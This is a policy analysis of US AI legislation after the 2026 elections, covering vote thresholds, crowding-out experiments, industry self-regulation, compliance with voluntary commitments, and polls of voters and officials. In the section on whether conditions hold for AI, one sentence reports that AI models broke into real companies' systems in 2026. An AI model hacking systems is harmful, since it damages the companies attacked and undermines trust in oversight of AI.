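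The restrictions on Blackwell chips would also cost less than they seem to. Nvidia already tells investors to expect no revenue from China, and Trump has repeatedly said China should not get Blackwell chips. The ban starts one generation above the H200, which he has allowed Nvidia to sell there. The restrictions would therefore mostly turn the president's stated policy into law.

If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the 18-month ban would expire in June 2028, about seven months before the next president takes office, unless officials or Congress extend it. The remote access provisions might last longer, and they would give the Commerce Department's November rule a clearer legal basis.

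### The votes from January 2027

In the November 3, 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats and Republicans at least 173. Democrats will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new House members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. Democrats took six governorships from Republicans and will hold 30, which could lead to more state AI laws and make industry more eager for a federal limit on them.

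The table shows how many Republicans a bill needs if every Democrat supports it.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 of about 176 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

A bill needs votes from about one in eleven Republican senators if Trump accepts it. Overriding his veto takes one in four, as well as more than one in six House Republicans. Democrats could change the Senate's rules to let 51 votes end debate, but Trump could still veto bills. For the next two years, his position matters more than the 60-vote rule.

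AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. In September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relied on measures such as internal and external audits. The accord gives Trump a reason to argue that a statute is unnecessary, but it would also make it harder for him to call audits unworkable, since the companies have accepted them in principle.

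The table also assumes that Democrats vote together. A bill needs another Republican vote for each Democrat who votes no. If 60 House Democrats refused to support a federal ceiling, it would need at least 19 Republicans to pass the House. If 16 Democratic senators refused, it would need 20 of the 44 Republicans to end debate.

The FRONTIER Act's main difficulty is whether its federal standards should be a ceiling or a floor for state laws. As introduced, with a ceiling, it could probably win many Republicans, but Democratic leaders would decide whether it got a vote. Lieu, who will hold the fourth-ranking Democratic post in the House, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Trahan's version with a floor could pass the House with Democratic votes alone. It would then need Trump's acceptance or the support of 11 Republican senators, and it would protect the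 state laws that his executive order targets. The White House called even Utah's modest bill "unfixable," so a veto seems more likely than not.

One possible compromise would let existing state AI laws exceed the federal standard but temporarily bar new ones from doing so. The limit on new state laws and the federal duties would expire together. Each side would give up something it has publicly demanded, and nobody has published such a bill.

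The best time for Republicans to trade safety rules for preemption may have been before the election, when they controlled the floor. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*), and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. Democrats now have a reason to wait until January, when they can write a stronger version. That version may pass the House more easily, but Trump may be less likely to sign it.

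The AI Kill Switch Act is more likely to become law than its cost to developers suggests. It gives the executive branch more power and doesn't depend on overriding state laws, so Trump has less reason to veto it than a bill that would limit him. Lieu wants a vote before January 3, and he will be in a good position to ask again afterward if he doesn't get one. But having one Republican cosponsor in the House is little evidence that four Republican senators would support the bill. Companies would also object to giving Homeland Security a power that a hostile administration could abuse.

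The bills on CAISI and whistleblowers could probably win the votes of four Republican senators. Trump's officials chose to keep CAISI, and Republicans sponsored both bills. Their problem is getting floor time, and members may hold them back to include in a larger package and attract votes for it. Obernolte and Trahan did this in June by putting CAISI's funding and whistleblower protections in the same draft as the freeze on state laws. A broad AI bill could go to as many as eight House committees, and some incoming chairs are already resisting a special AI committee that might take over their work, according to Lau and colleagues.

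The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will almost certainly not become law before 2029. If 36 of the 56 Democratic senators supported it, it would need 24 Republican votes to end debate and 31 to override a veto. A severe accident could change that, but Trump would probably have to change his mind too. The bill could still help less drastic bills by making them look moderate, as SB 1047 may have done for SB 53.

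## Experiments on cheaper alternatives

Several experiments have found that a cheap policy can reduce support for a stronger one. Nearly all of them concern environmental policy, and no published experiment appears to have tested the effect on AI policy. They also measure what people say they support, which only partly determines whether a law passes.

Experiments are useful here because researchers can't tell from the record of actual bills whether a mild bill crowded out a strict one or the strict one would have failed anyway. California's governor, for example, vetoed SB 1047 before the milder SB 53 existed. In an experiment, researchers can offer the mild option to a random half of the participants and see whether that half supports the strict one less than the other half does.

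### When an industry regulates itself

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent strict regulation by adopting modest rules of their own. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental regulation. The conservation group Audubon helped with the study of activists. Participants learned about voluntary programs in which companies limited some environmental harm, and the researchers measured how much regulation participants still wanted. According to Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the experiments covered six environmental issues, including a possible ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks.

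Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The promises swayed even officials, who might be expected to notice when a promise falls far short of a rule. The result for officials is the most relevant to AI, because many AI rules never go before voters.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In a 2017 draft of the same paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined. This makes sense because lawmakers still have an obvious reason to regulate if a few large polluters stay out.

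Dana and Nadler found that corporate action can also have the opposite effect. In two studies of practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, support for making a practice compulsory could increase when companies announced that they were adopting it. One explanation is that the announcement makes people see the issue as one that needs regulation. The effect differed with people's political orientation, so the same announcement may not increase support in both parties.

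These results may conflict less than they seem to. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules far stricter than the companies' voluntary measures, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the same practice the companies had volunteered. A company that switches to cage-free eggs shows that the switch is affordable, and may then want the law to require it of competitors. A modest recycling program would not show that a packaging ban is affordable.

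If that is right, voluntary safety plans should help laws like SB 53, which mostly requires what leading developers already did, and hurt licensing proposals. But neither study directly compared the two kinds of law.

### When a government offers a mild option

A "nudge" is a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding anything or charging them much, for example by changing what happens if they do nothing. Critics had worried that nudges would displace stronger policies. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped to popularize nudges, pointed out that the only source cited for this claim was a newspaper op-ed, which George Loewenstein had co-written. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recount in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that Thaler's remark prompted them to test the claim in experiments, which they published in 2019.

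The six experiments each had between about 200 and 1,200 participants. The nudge would have required electricity companies to enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The stronger policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In the first experiment, participants imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, while the other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 15 percentage points lower in the second group, even though participants in that group could adopt both policies.

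The table shows support for the stronger policy in each test. In the last five rows, every participant considered both policies, and the researchers varied which one participants decided on first.

| Test | Stronger policy | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First online sample | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first test | Carbon tax | 72% | 63%* |
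| Repeat, with the tax's costs spelled out | Carbon tax | 46% | 38%* |
| Related nudge (green energy) | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% |
| Unrelated nudge (retirement saving) | Carbon tax | 44% | 44% |
| Order of decisions | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| Order of decisions | Larger Social Security program | 59% | 41% |
| Policy school alumni | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| Policy school alumni | Larger Social Security program | 64% | 54%* |
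| Second test of order | Carbon tax | 70% | 60%* |

*Drop not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Support fell in all nine tests where the nudge addressed the same problem as the stronger policy, although only five of the drops were statistically significant on their own. The nudge for retirement saving had no effect on support for a carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

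The alumni were the study's participants most similar to the people who write laws. Nearly all had a master's degree, and just over half had held a job that influenced public policy. They still supported the tax less when they had decided on the nudge first. They also rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, although economists generally consider a carbon tax far more powerful.

The final experiment tested whether information could prevent the drop. Support for the tax was 70% in the group that decided on it first and 60% in the group that decided on the nudge first. A third group also decided on the nudge first, but the researchers told them that it would do little and that most carbon emissions came from other sources. In that group, 72% supported the tax. Support for the nudge was about the same in the third group (79%) as in the second (82%). Telling people that the tax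 revenue could reduce other taxes worked equally well.

Hagmann and colleagues conclude that such information eliminates crowding out. That is plausible, but their design can't quite establish it because they never gave the same information to people who decided on the tax first. Hearing that most emissions come from elsewhere might make anyone more favorable to a carbon tax, whether or not they had just considered a nudge. The information may therefore have outweighed the crowding out instead of removing it. Either way, campaigners benefit from saying plainly how little the mild policy does.

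### Replications and contrary results

Thinking about their own past efforts can have a related effect on people. In experiments in Japan, published in 2017, the political scientist Seth Werfel had some participants report what they had done to save energy, and they became less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Werfel attributes this to a feeling that there has already been enough progress, and suspects that praise for companies' efforts can have the same effect.

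A New Zealand team found something similar in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022). According to Landcare Research, the survey covered 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home, which reduced their support for national climate policy. It was less likely to reduce their support for biodiversity policy. As in the American experiments, the effect was mostly limited to the problem the small step addressed.

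*Moderating spillover*, by contrast, reports that thinking about one's own green behavior rarely harms support for climate policy and can increase it. The harm appeared only under particular conditions, including that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals instead of industry.

This is partly reassuring for AI safety rules, because their costs fall on a few large companies. But the research concerned people's own behavior, whereas a promise by companies or a mild law may displace AI rules. Malhotra and colleagues also found crowding out with a ban on plastic packaging, which would likewise fall mainly on industry at first.

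How officials present a small step may matter as well. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviews this evidence and recommends describing small actions as steps toward a larger goal. A governor who signs a transparency law could call it a start instead of a solution, although governors usually want credit for having solved something.

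### A model of self-regulation and delay

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models the same problem from the companies' side. The model includes companies, activists who can organize boycotts, and a regulator. Its results depend on whether the regulator is active.

In this model, when there is no active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activism helps activists and costs companies money. When there is an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent a public rule, and they gain while activists lose. Self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but also causes delay.

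A simplified version with invented numbers and without the boycott shows what causes the delay. Each year, a company and a regulator decide at the same time whether to act, and the harm stops once either does.

- Each year of delay does 2 units of harm to the public.
- Writing and enforcing a rule costs the regulator 8.
- A public rule costs the company 4 more than regulating itself.
- Each year in which nobody acts saves the company 1.

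Neither the regulator nor the company can stick to a predictable choice. If the regulator were certain to act this year, the company would regulate itself to avoid the rule. But if the company were certain to regulate itself, the regulator would save its money and wait. And if the regulator were certain to wait, the company would wait too, so the regulator would have to act.

The only stable outcome is for each side to act with some probability, set so that the other side gains nothing by switching between acting and waiting. If *q* is the regulator's chance of acting in a given year, waiting exposes the company to a loss of 4 with probability *q* and otherwise saves it 1. These balance when

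4 × *q* = 1 × (1 − *q*), so *q* = 20%.

If *p* is the company's chance of acting, waiting saves the regulator 8 with probability *p* and otherwise costs the public 2. These balance when

8 × *p* = 2 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 20%.

Each year there is a 64% chance (80% × 80%) that neither the company nor the regulator acts, so the harm lasts about 1.8 years on average. If the company could not regulate itself, the regulator would act immediately, provided it expected the harm to last more than four years.

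The delay causes about 3.6 units of harm and saves the regulator about 3.6 in costs, so a regulator that counts both is no better off. The company gains 4. Activists are worse off because they care about the harm but not the regulator's budget.

A harsher rule makes the wait longer in this example. If the rule cost the company 9 more than self-regulation, a 10% yearly chance of it would be enough to keep the company worried, and the average wait would rise to about 2.6 years. Advocates might therefore get voluntary promises from an AI company for longer by threatening it with licensing than with audits.

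Egorov and Harstad note that their results fit a broad pattern of more self-regulation and activism in the United States and more public regulation in Europe. AI policy has mostly followed this pattern, at least at the US federal level.

The simplified example is too optimistic about AI in assuming that self-regulation ends the harm. A developer's promise to test its models might satisfy a regulator without making the models safe, and the public would then face the delay and get little in return.

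### When weak policies lead to strong ones

Weak climate policies have sometimes made stronger ones easier to adopt. In 2015 the political scientist Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued that support for renewable energy, such as subsidies and purchase requirements, built up industries that later backed limits on carbon emissions. Cheaper solar and wind power also made those limits less costly.

In 2002 California began requiring utilities to buy more renewable power, and in 2006 it passed a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Oil companies funded a 2010 ballot measure to suspend that law. Clean-energy companies and investors helped pay for the campaign against the measure, and voters rejected it.

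This seems to contradict the experiments, but they tested different policies. A requirement to buy renewable power gives money to companies that would earn even more under a stricter climate policy. A default setting on an electricity bill creates few such companies, and a voluntary promise creates none. The effect of a weak policy may therefore depend more on what it pays for than on how weak it is.

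The two kinds of evidence also cover different periods. The experiments measured opinions within minutes, before any company could have grown or anyone had experienced the policy, whereas sequencing takes years. A mild policy could reduce support for a strict one at first and increase it a decade later, but that could be too late if the worst dangers from AI come soon.

The historical cases, like the classic studies of policy feedback, are biased because researchers tend to pick successes. It is therefore unclear how often a weak policy failed to lead to a stronger one.

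The Illinois audit requirement is the clearest case of policy sequencing in AI. Unlike California's climate policy, it had no new industry pushing for it, but California's AI rules had already made it easier for developers to accept.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The best-known voluntary program in AI is a set of eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well all 16 had kept the commitments.

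They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outsiders to probe its models for dangers. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

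Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) therefore averaged a little over half. This is worrying because stolen weights would let someone else run a dangerous model without its safeguards.

The scores are better evidence of what companies disclosed than of what they did. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, but just one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing, for good security reasons. Some companies that scored zero mostly don't develop models. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior, since the company might have done the same things without signing.

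The July 2023 wording was also lenient, covering only models more powerful overall than any released at the time. A company could sign and then release a model that matched its rivals' best without the commitments applying to it. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model.

Unlike Biden's AI order, the commitments lasted beyond his presidency. But Wang and colleagues found no mechanism for monitoring them, so keeping them put almost no burden on the companies.

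### Whether the conditions hold for AI

Crowding out seems most likely when nearly every company joins a voluntary program, which is easier to achieve in AI than in most industries. A president who wants commitments from the leading American developers has to persuade fewer than ten companies, and most of them signed in the first round in 2023.

In a concentrated industry, a single company's absence can also leave out a large share of the risk. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer was among the 16. The accord that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September 2026 may come closer to full American participation. Supporters of regulation can argue that voluntary promises leave out Chinese companies, and opponents can answer that an American statute would also struggle to reach them.

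People also have to believe that the voluntary program works. In the carbon tax experiments, participants readily overestimated the nudge's effect until someone corrected them. Scores like those of Wang and colleagues could similarly correct people's beliefs about voluntary AI programs, but an average of 53% will alarm people more than OpenAI's 83%, and companies can choose which number to mention. Accidents are probably more effective. After AI models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, it became harder to argue that voluntary testing was enough.

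A mild policy should mainly displace strict policies on the same problem. The Take It Down Act deals with intimate images, so it probably does little to weaken support for frontier safety rules. A federal transparency law for frontier developers is much more likely to displace licensing, because legislators could reasonably feel they had already dealt with the issue. If legislators think of "AI" as one problem rather than several, though, even the Take It Down Act could weaken support for frontier safety rules.

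The events after the 2023 commitments don't settle whether voluntary commitments crowd out regulation. Biden signed his much broader executive order three months after the first companies signed, so the commitments didn't stop the White House from going further. The companies agreed to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, which suggests that they were meant to be temporary. Congress passed no such regulations, but it might not have done so without the commitments either. The long delay to Britain's AI law looks more like crowding out.

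### How much crowding out would cost

Even if crowding out is real, a mild policy can still be worth having. In the nine relevant tests in the table, the nudge reduced support for the stronger policy by about 12% to 42% of its original level. As a rough guess, a mild AI law might reduce a strict law's chance of passing by the same proportions.

If the strict law started with a 20% chance of passing, its chance would fall by 2 to 8 percentage points, to between about 12% and 18%. If the mild law were certain to pass, it would be worth having as long as it did more than about 2% to 8% as much good as the strict one. Most transparency laws would probably do that much good.

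The result changes if the strict law has a good chance of passing. The same proportional drops would lower a 60% chance by about 7 to 25 percentage points. To make up for that, the mild law would have to do up to a quarter as much good as the strict one, which is much harder for a law that can't stop a dangerous release. Crowding out is therefore a serious worry for proposals close to passing, but a small one for proposals unlikely to pass, such as a ban on superintelligence.

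These estimates could be wrong because legislators don't adopt policies in proportion to public support, and a small drop in support could lose a bill the last few votes it needs. The calculation also ignores sequencing, and including it would make the mild law more attractive.

### The missing experiment on AI

A good experiment on AI would ask people about one strict policy, such as a rule that the government must approve the most capable models before release. The researchers would randomly divide participants into six groups, which would read that:

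- no other policy exists;
- every leading developer has promised to test its models;
- only half of them have promised this;
- every developer has promised it, but an outside review found that companies could show they had kept only about half of their commitments;
- a law already requires developers to publish safety plans;
- a law already bans sexual deepfakes.

Comparing the second and third groups would test whether participation matters as much for AI as it does for environmental programs. The fourth group would test whether bad news about compliance cancels the effect, and the last would test whether any AI law makes people feel the government has done enough. Another group should read the bad news without first hearing of a universal promise, to avoid the gap in the final carbon tax experiment.

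The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 50%. Recruiting enough voters would be easy, but recruiting enough legislators, whose answers matter more, would be hard. About 14% of the policy school alumni whom Hagmann and colleagues contacted completed the survey. If the same share of the roughly 7,400 US state legislators took part, the experiment would have just over 1,000 participants, enough for only two groups. The first and fifth groups would probably be the most useful to compare, because state legislators are already deciding whether to add stricter rules to transparency laws.

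A second survey a few months later could show whether the effect lasts, but it could not detect sequencing, which takes years. To detect sequencing, researchers could compare states where a transparency bill narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed, and count how many in each group later adopted something stricter. Only three states have passed a frontier AI law so far, far too few for this comparison.

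## Surveys of voters and officials

In surveys, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans support strict AI rules, including a requirement that the government approve advanced models before release. No American legislature has enacted that requirement. Surveys help show where the parties disagree and how much voters care, but they are poor predictors of which AI bills will pass.

### Choosing between safety and innovation

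An ordinary poll lets people favor safety in one question and faster progress in the next. A conjoint experiment makes them choose between whole policies whose features vary at random, so researchers can measure how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

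- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Proposals aimed at safety did 12 percentage points better than those aimed at innovation. People also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

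These gaps are differences between marginal means. A marginal mean is the share of the time that people chose a proposal with a certain feature, averaged over all its other features. Take 1,000 pairs, which contain 1,000 safety proposals and 1,000 innovation proposals. In about 430 pairs both proposals had the same purpose. Half of those, 215 pairs, offered only safety, so people had to choose one safety proposal and reject the other. The remaining 570 pairs set safety against innovation, and the results imply that people chose safety in about 347 of them. The marginal mean for safety is therefore

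(215 + 347) ÷ 1,000 = 56.2%.

The marginal mean for innovation is 43.8%, about 12 points lower than for safety. A feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. Safety won 347 of the 570 times it was at stake (61%), so the gap understates how often it won in those cases.

The preference for safety was 17 points in the United States, compared with 22 in the United Kingdom and 21 in Germany. In India and China it was 3 points or less, which could be due to chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg consider the current US approach close to one that combines innovation, self-regulation and national rules. Their estimates imply that Americans would choose such a proposal about 40% of the time, and one that combines safety, government authority and international rules about 60% of the time.

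Some of these preferences are weak. People chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. When choosing between rules written by governments and rules written by firms, they chose governments only about 53% of the time, so the order of the proposals mattered more than who would write the rules. The order was random, so this effect doesn't bias the results, but it suggests that many people had no firm view on who should regulate AI.

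Left-right ideology made little difference to what people chose. However, the researchers measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and personal responsibility, and did not compare Democrats with Republicans. The result can't rule out a party divide in the United States.

Social position mattered more. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Most legislators belong to the first group, so they may care less about safety relative to innovation than their voters do.

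Participants in the experiment also didn't have to weigh safety against drawbacks such as slower medical research or more expensive products. None of the proposals dealt with frontier models.

### Support by party

The poll question closest to licensing dates from February 2025. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% of Americans supported mandatory safety measures for advanced models together with approval by a government board before release. Another 7% preferred no regulation of developers, and 20% were unsure. Those figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't choose a milder rule. Offering one would probably have reduced the 73%, as offering a nudge reduced support for a carbon tax.

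CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, surveyed people in mid-2025 about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons and an agency to enforce it. Participants first read briefings and the strongest arguments on each side, so their answers are probably more considered than most survey responses. The treaty had 74% support, down from 81% in 2024.

Other polls asked broader questions. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, found support for guardrails. Gallup asked about developing AI with other countries, and Fox News (2026) asked about coordinating regulation with them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too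 fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago.

| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government board should approve advanced models before release | Transformer | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| A treaty should ban lethal autonomous weapons | CISSM | 77% | 75% | 2 |
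| AI needs guardrails | Cawley | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| The US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries | Fox News | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| The US should develop AI with a larger group of allies | Gallup | 58% | 30% | 28 |

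The parties agree most on specific restrictions and least on foreign cooperation, the pace of AI and the government's record. Republicans mostly opposed coordinating AI rules with other countries, but three-quarters of them supported a treaty on autonomous weapons after reading the arguments. A campaign for an international agreement would probably win more Republican support by naming the danger the agreement would prevent than by praising cooperation.

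Gallup also found majority support for having independent experts test AI systems. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Respondents preferred to slow it down, an option few polls explicitly offer, and their views didn't closely follow party lines.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Support for AI regulation also rose among local US politicians after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell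 from 32 points to 16.

Officials' support varied more by policy than the public's does in the table. Across both years, 80% favored stricter data privacy rules and 72% favored regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Only 52% favored checking hiring software for bias, and 24% favored a universal basic income as a response to AI. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI's effects but disagreed more about policy, so more information about the dangers might not be enough to bring the parties together.

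These surveys are now mostly of historical interest because they predate Biden's executive order, the first state frontier bills and Trump's campaign against state AI laws. Local officials also don't vote on federal or state bills, and 52% of them felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The surveys are still useful as a warning that a survey taken before a major AI event may be a poor guide to opinion after it, since one prominent product release coincided with a 25-point rise among Republicans.

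### Data centers and the 2026 elections

AI became a campaign issue in 2026 mainly through data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures in ten states on November 3. Voters chose new limits or requirements in all of them except one in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm's slightly higher count of 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

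The 40 wins overstate how uniform opinion is, because opponents chose many of the places that voted. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). But an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers in the country, and even more opposed one in their own community, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

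Exit polls give different impressions of how much data centers affected votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. The CNN Voter Poll used a stricter measure, asking which issues were crucial. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports that 88% of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate would oppose a data center in their community, but fewer than 30% called the issue crucial to their vote. In the same group, 62% called government corruption crucial and 59% the cost of living.

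Even people who call an issue crucial may have voted the same way without it. Most Republicans opposed a local data center but still voted mostly for Republican candidates. In Ohio, which Trump had carried three times, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat by about five points. Data centers may have moved votes there, but Democrats also gained in many other races. Keith Durkin, who directs a policy institute at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against reading too much into the results.

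It is also unclear which party benefits. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes an exit poll released by Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. But on AI in general, AP-NORC found in September that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more, 21% Republicans more and 39% neither. Roughly half of Democratic House voters told CNN's pollsters that neither party could handle AI. Democrats may have gained from opposing data centers without persuading people that they have a good policy on AI.

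### What voters are worried about

The local measures mostly dealt with electricity, land and local control, not catastrophic risk. The most common measure in the Midwest was a cap on a facility's power demand, typically 25 megawatts, reflecting worries about the grid and household bills. Jamil Davis, who organized for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people he visited almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. Navigator Research likewise found that the greatest concern about data centers was that they would use too much energy and raise bills.

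These measures would do little to make a dangerous model safer, because a company can usually build in another town. They might slow AI development slightly if enough places adopted them. Some could last a long time, though. One Kansas measure bans the most water-intensive data centers for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A new city council therefore couldn't repeal it alone.

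When pollsters ask about larger dangers, many voters say they are worried. In the October ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. A third saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

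CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose data centers. A vote against a data center may therefore be partly a vote against AI, especially when the data center is the only AI question on the ballot. But a politician can more easily satisfy these voters by limiting their electricity bills, as Congress was considering before the election, than by regulating frontier models.

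### Why popular policies don't become law

Most voters are unlikely to punish a legislator for ignoring frontier AI. In a hypothetical district, 74% of voters support government approval of advanced models, but only 5% would change their vote over it, and those 5% favor it 4 to 1. Supporting the rule would gain the legislator at most three percentage points, and a well-funded opponent could threaten to take away more votes than that. No exit poll has shown that even 5% of voters chose a candidate because of frontier safety.

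Support in polls can also shrink when people consider the costs. In the carbon tax experiments, support was 26 points lower in a test that spelled out the tax's costs than in one that didn't. A similar drop would reduce support for requiring approval of AI models from 74% to 48%. The drop could be smaller for AI because companies would pay first, but opponents would tell voters that the rule would mean slower cures, fewer jobs and an advantage for China.

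Poll results about competition with China depend on the question asked. In 2024, TIME reported an AIPI poll in which a large majority of voters were skeptical that the United States should race ahead without domestic regulation to compete with China. But in the September 2026 CBS poll, most Americans thought the country needed to develop AI faster than China, even though most also wanted AI to slow down. Both sides in Congress can therefore cite a poll. People may reasonably want China to slow down too, but a domestic law can't make it do so.

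Voters are also divided over whether federal law should override state AI laws, a dispute that has held up federal legislation. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked who should take the lead in regulating AI, only 52% chose the federal government over the states, and some of them would presumably still let states pass stricter laws. A member of Congress can oppose a bill because it overrides state laws, or because it doesn't, and still claim to want AI regulation.

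Lobbying probably widens the gap between public opinion and law, especially on details that voters don't follow, such as the late changes that weakened California's SB 53. Spending seems to have had less effect on the data center votes. Mother Jones reports that, according to Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the projects, the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That ratio may be exaggerated, but the industry lost nearly everywhere. Spending may work better on a few dozen legislators than on voters who have already made up their minds about a nearby data center.

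A policy's chances also depend on how it becomes law. A town's voters can adopt a data center limit directly, whereas a federal AI bill needs committee time, 60 Senate votes and usually the president's signature. Advocates could avoid some of these obstacles by putting a frontier safety rule on the ballot in a state that allows citizen initiatives, such as California. They would be unlikely to win 40 out of 41 votes, though, because opponents could warn of lost jobs and voters would find the benefits harder to picture than a lower electricity bill.

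Polls seem more useful for predicting that some AI rules will eventually pass than for predicting which ones will. Support for requiring government approval of models is nearly as high as support for vague guardrails, yet no legislature has enacted such a requirement. If almost every proposal is popular, popularity can't explain why some pass and others fail. Cost to companies and the position of the governor or president explain more of the outcomes so far.

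### Are the parties moving apart?

The available surveys that repeated the same questions don't show a steady increase in party division over AI. The party gap among local officials halved between 2022 and 2023. In late 2025, Pew Research Center found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI, and the autonomous weapons treaty still had nearly equal support from both parties that year. The gaps of 22 and 24 points in the 2026 polls don't establish a trend, because those polls asked different questions from the 2025 poll that found an even split on approving models.

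Views of the government as a regulator have changed more clearly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. A Pew survey in March 2025 had already found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web (2026). The most likely reason is that Trump is now president. If so, the parties will probably swap positions again under a Democratic president.

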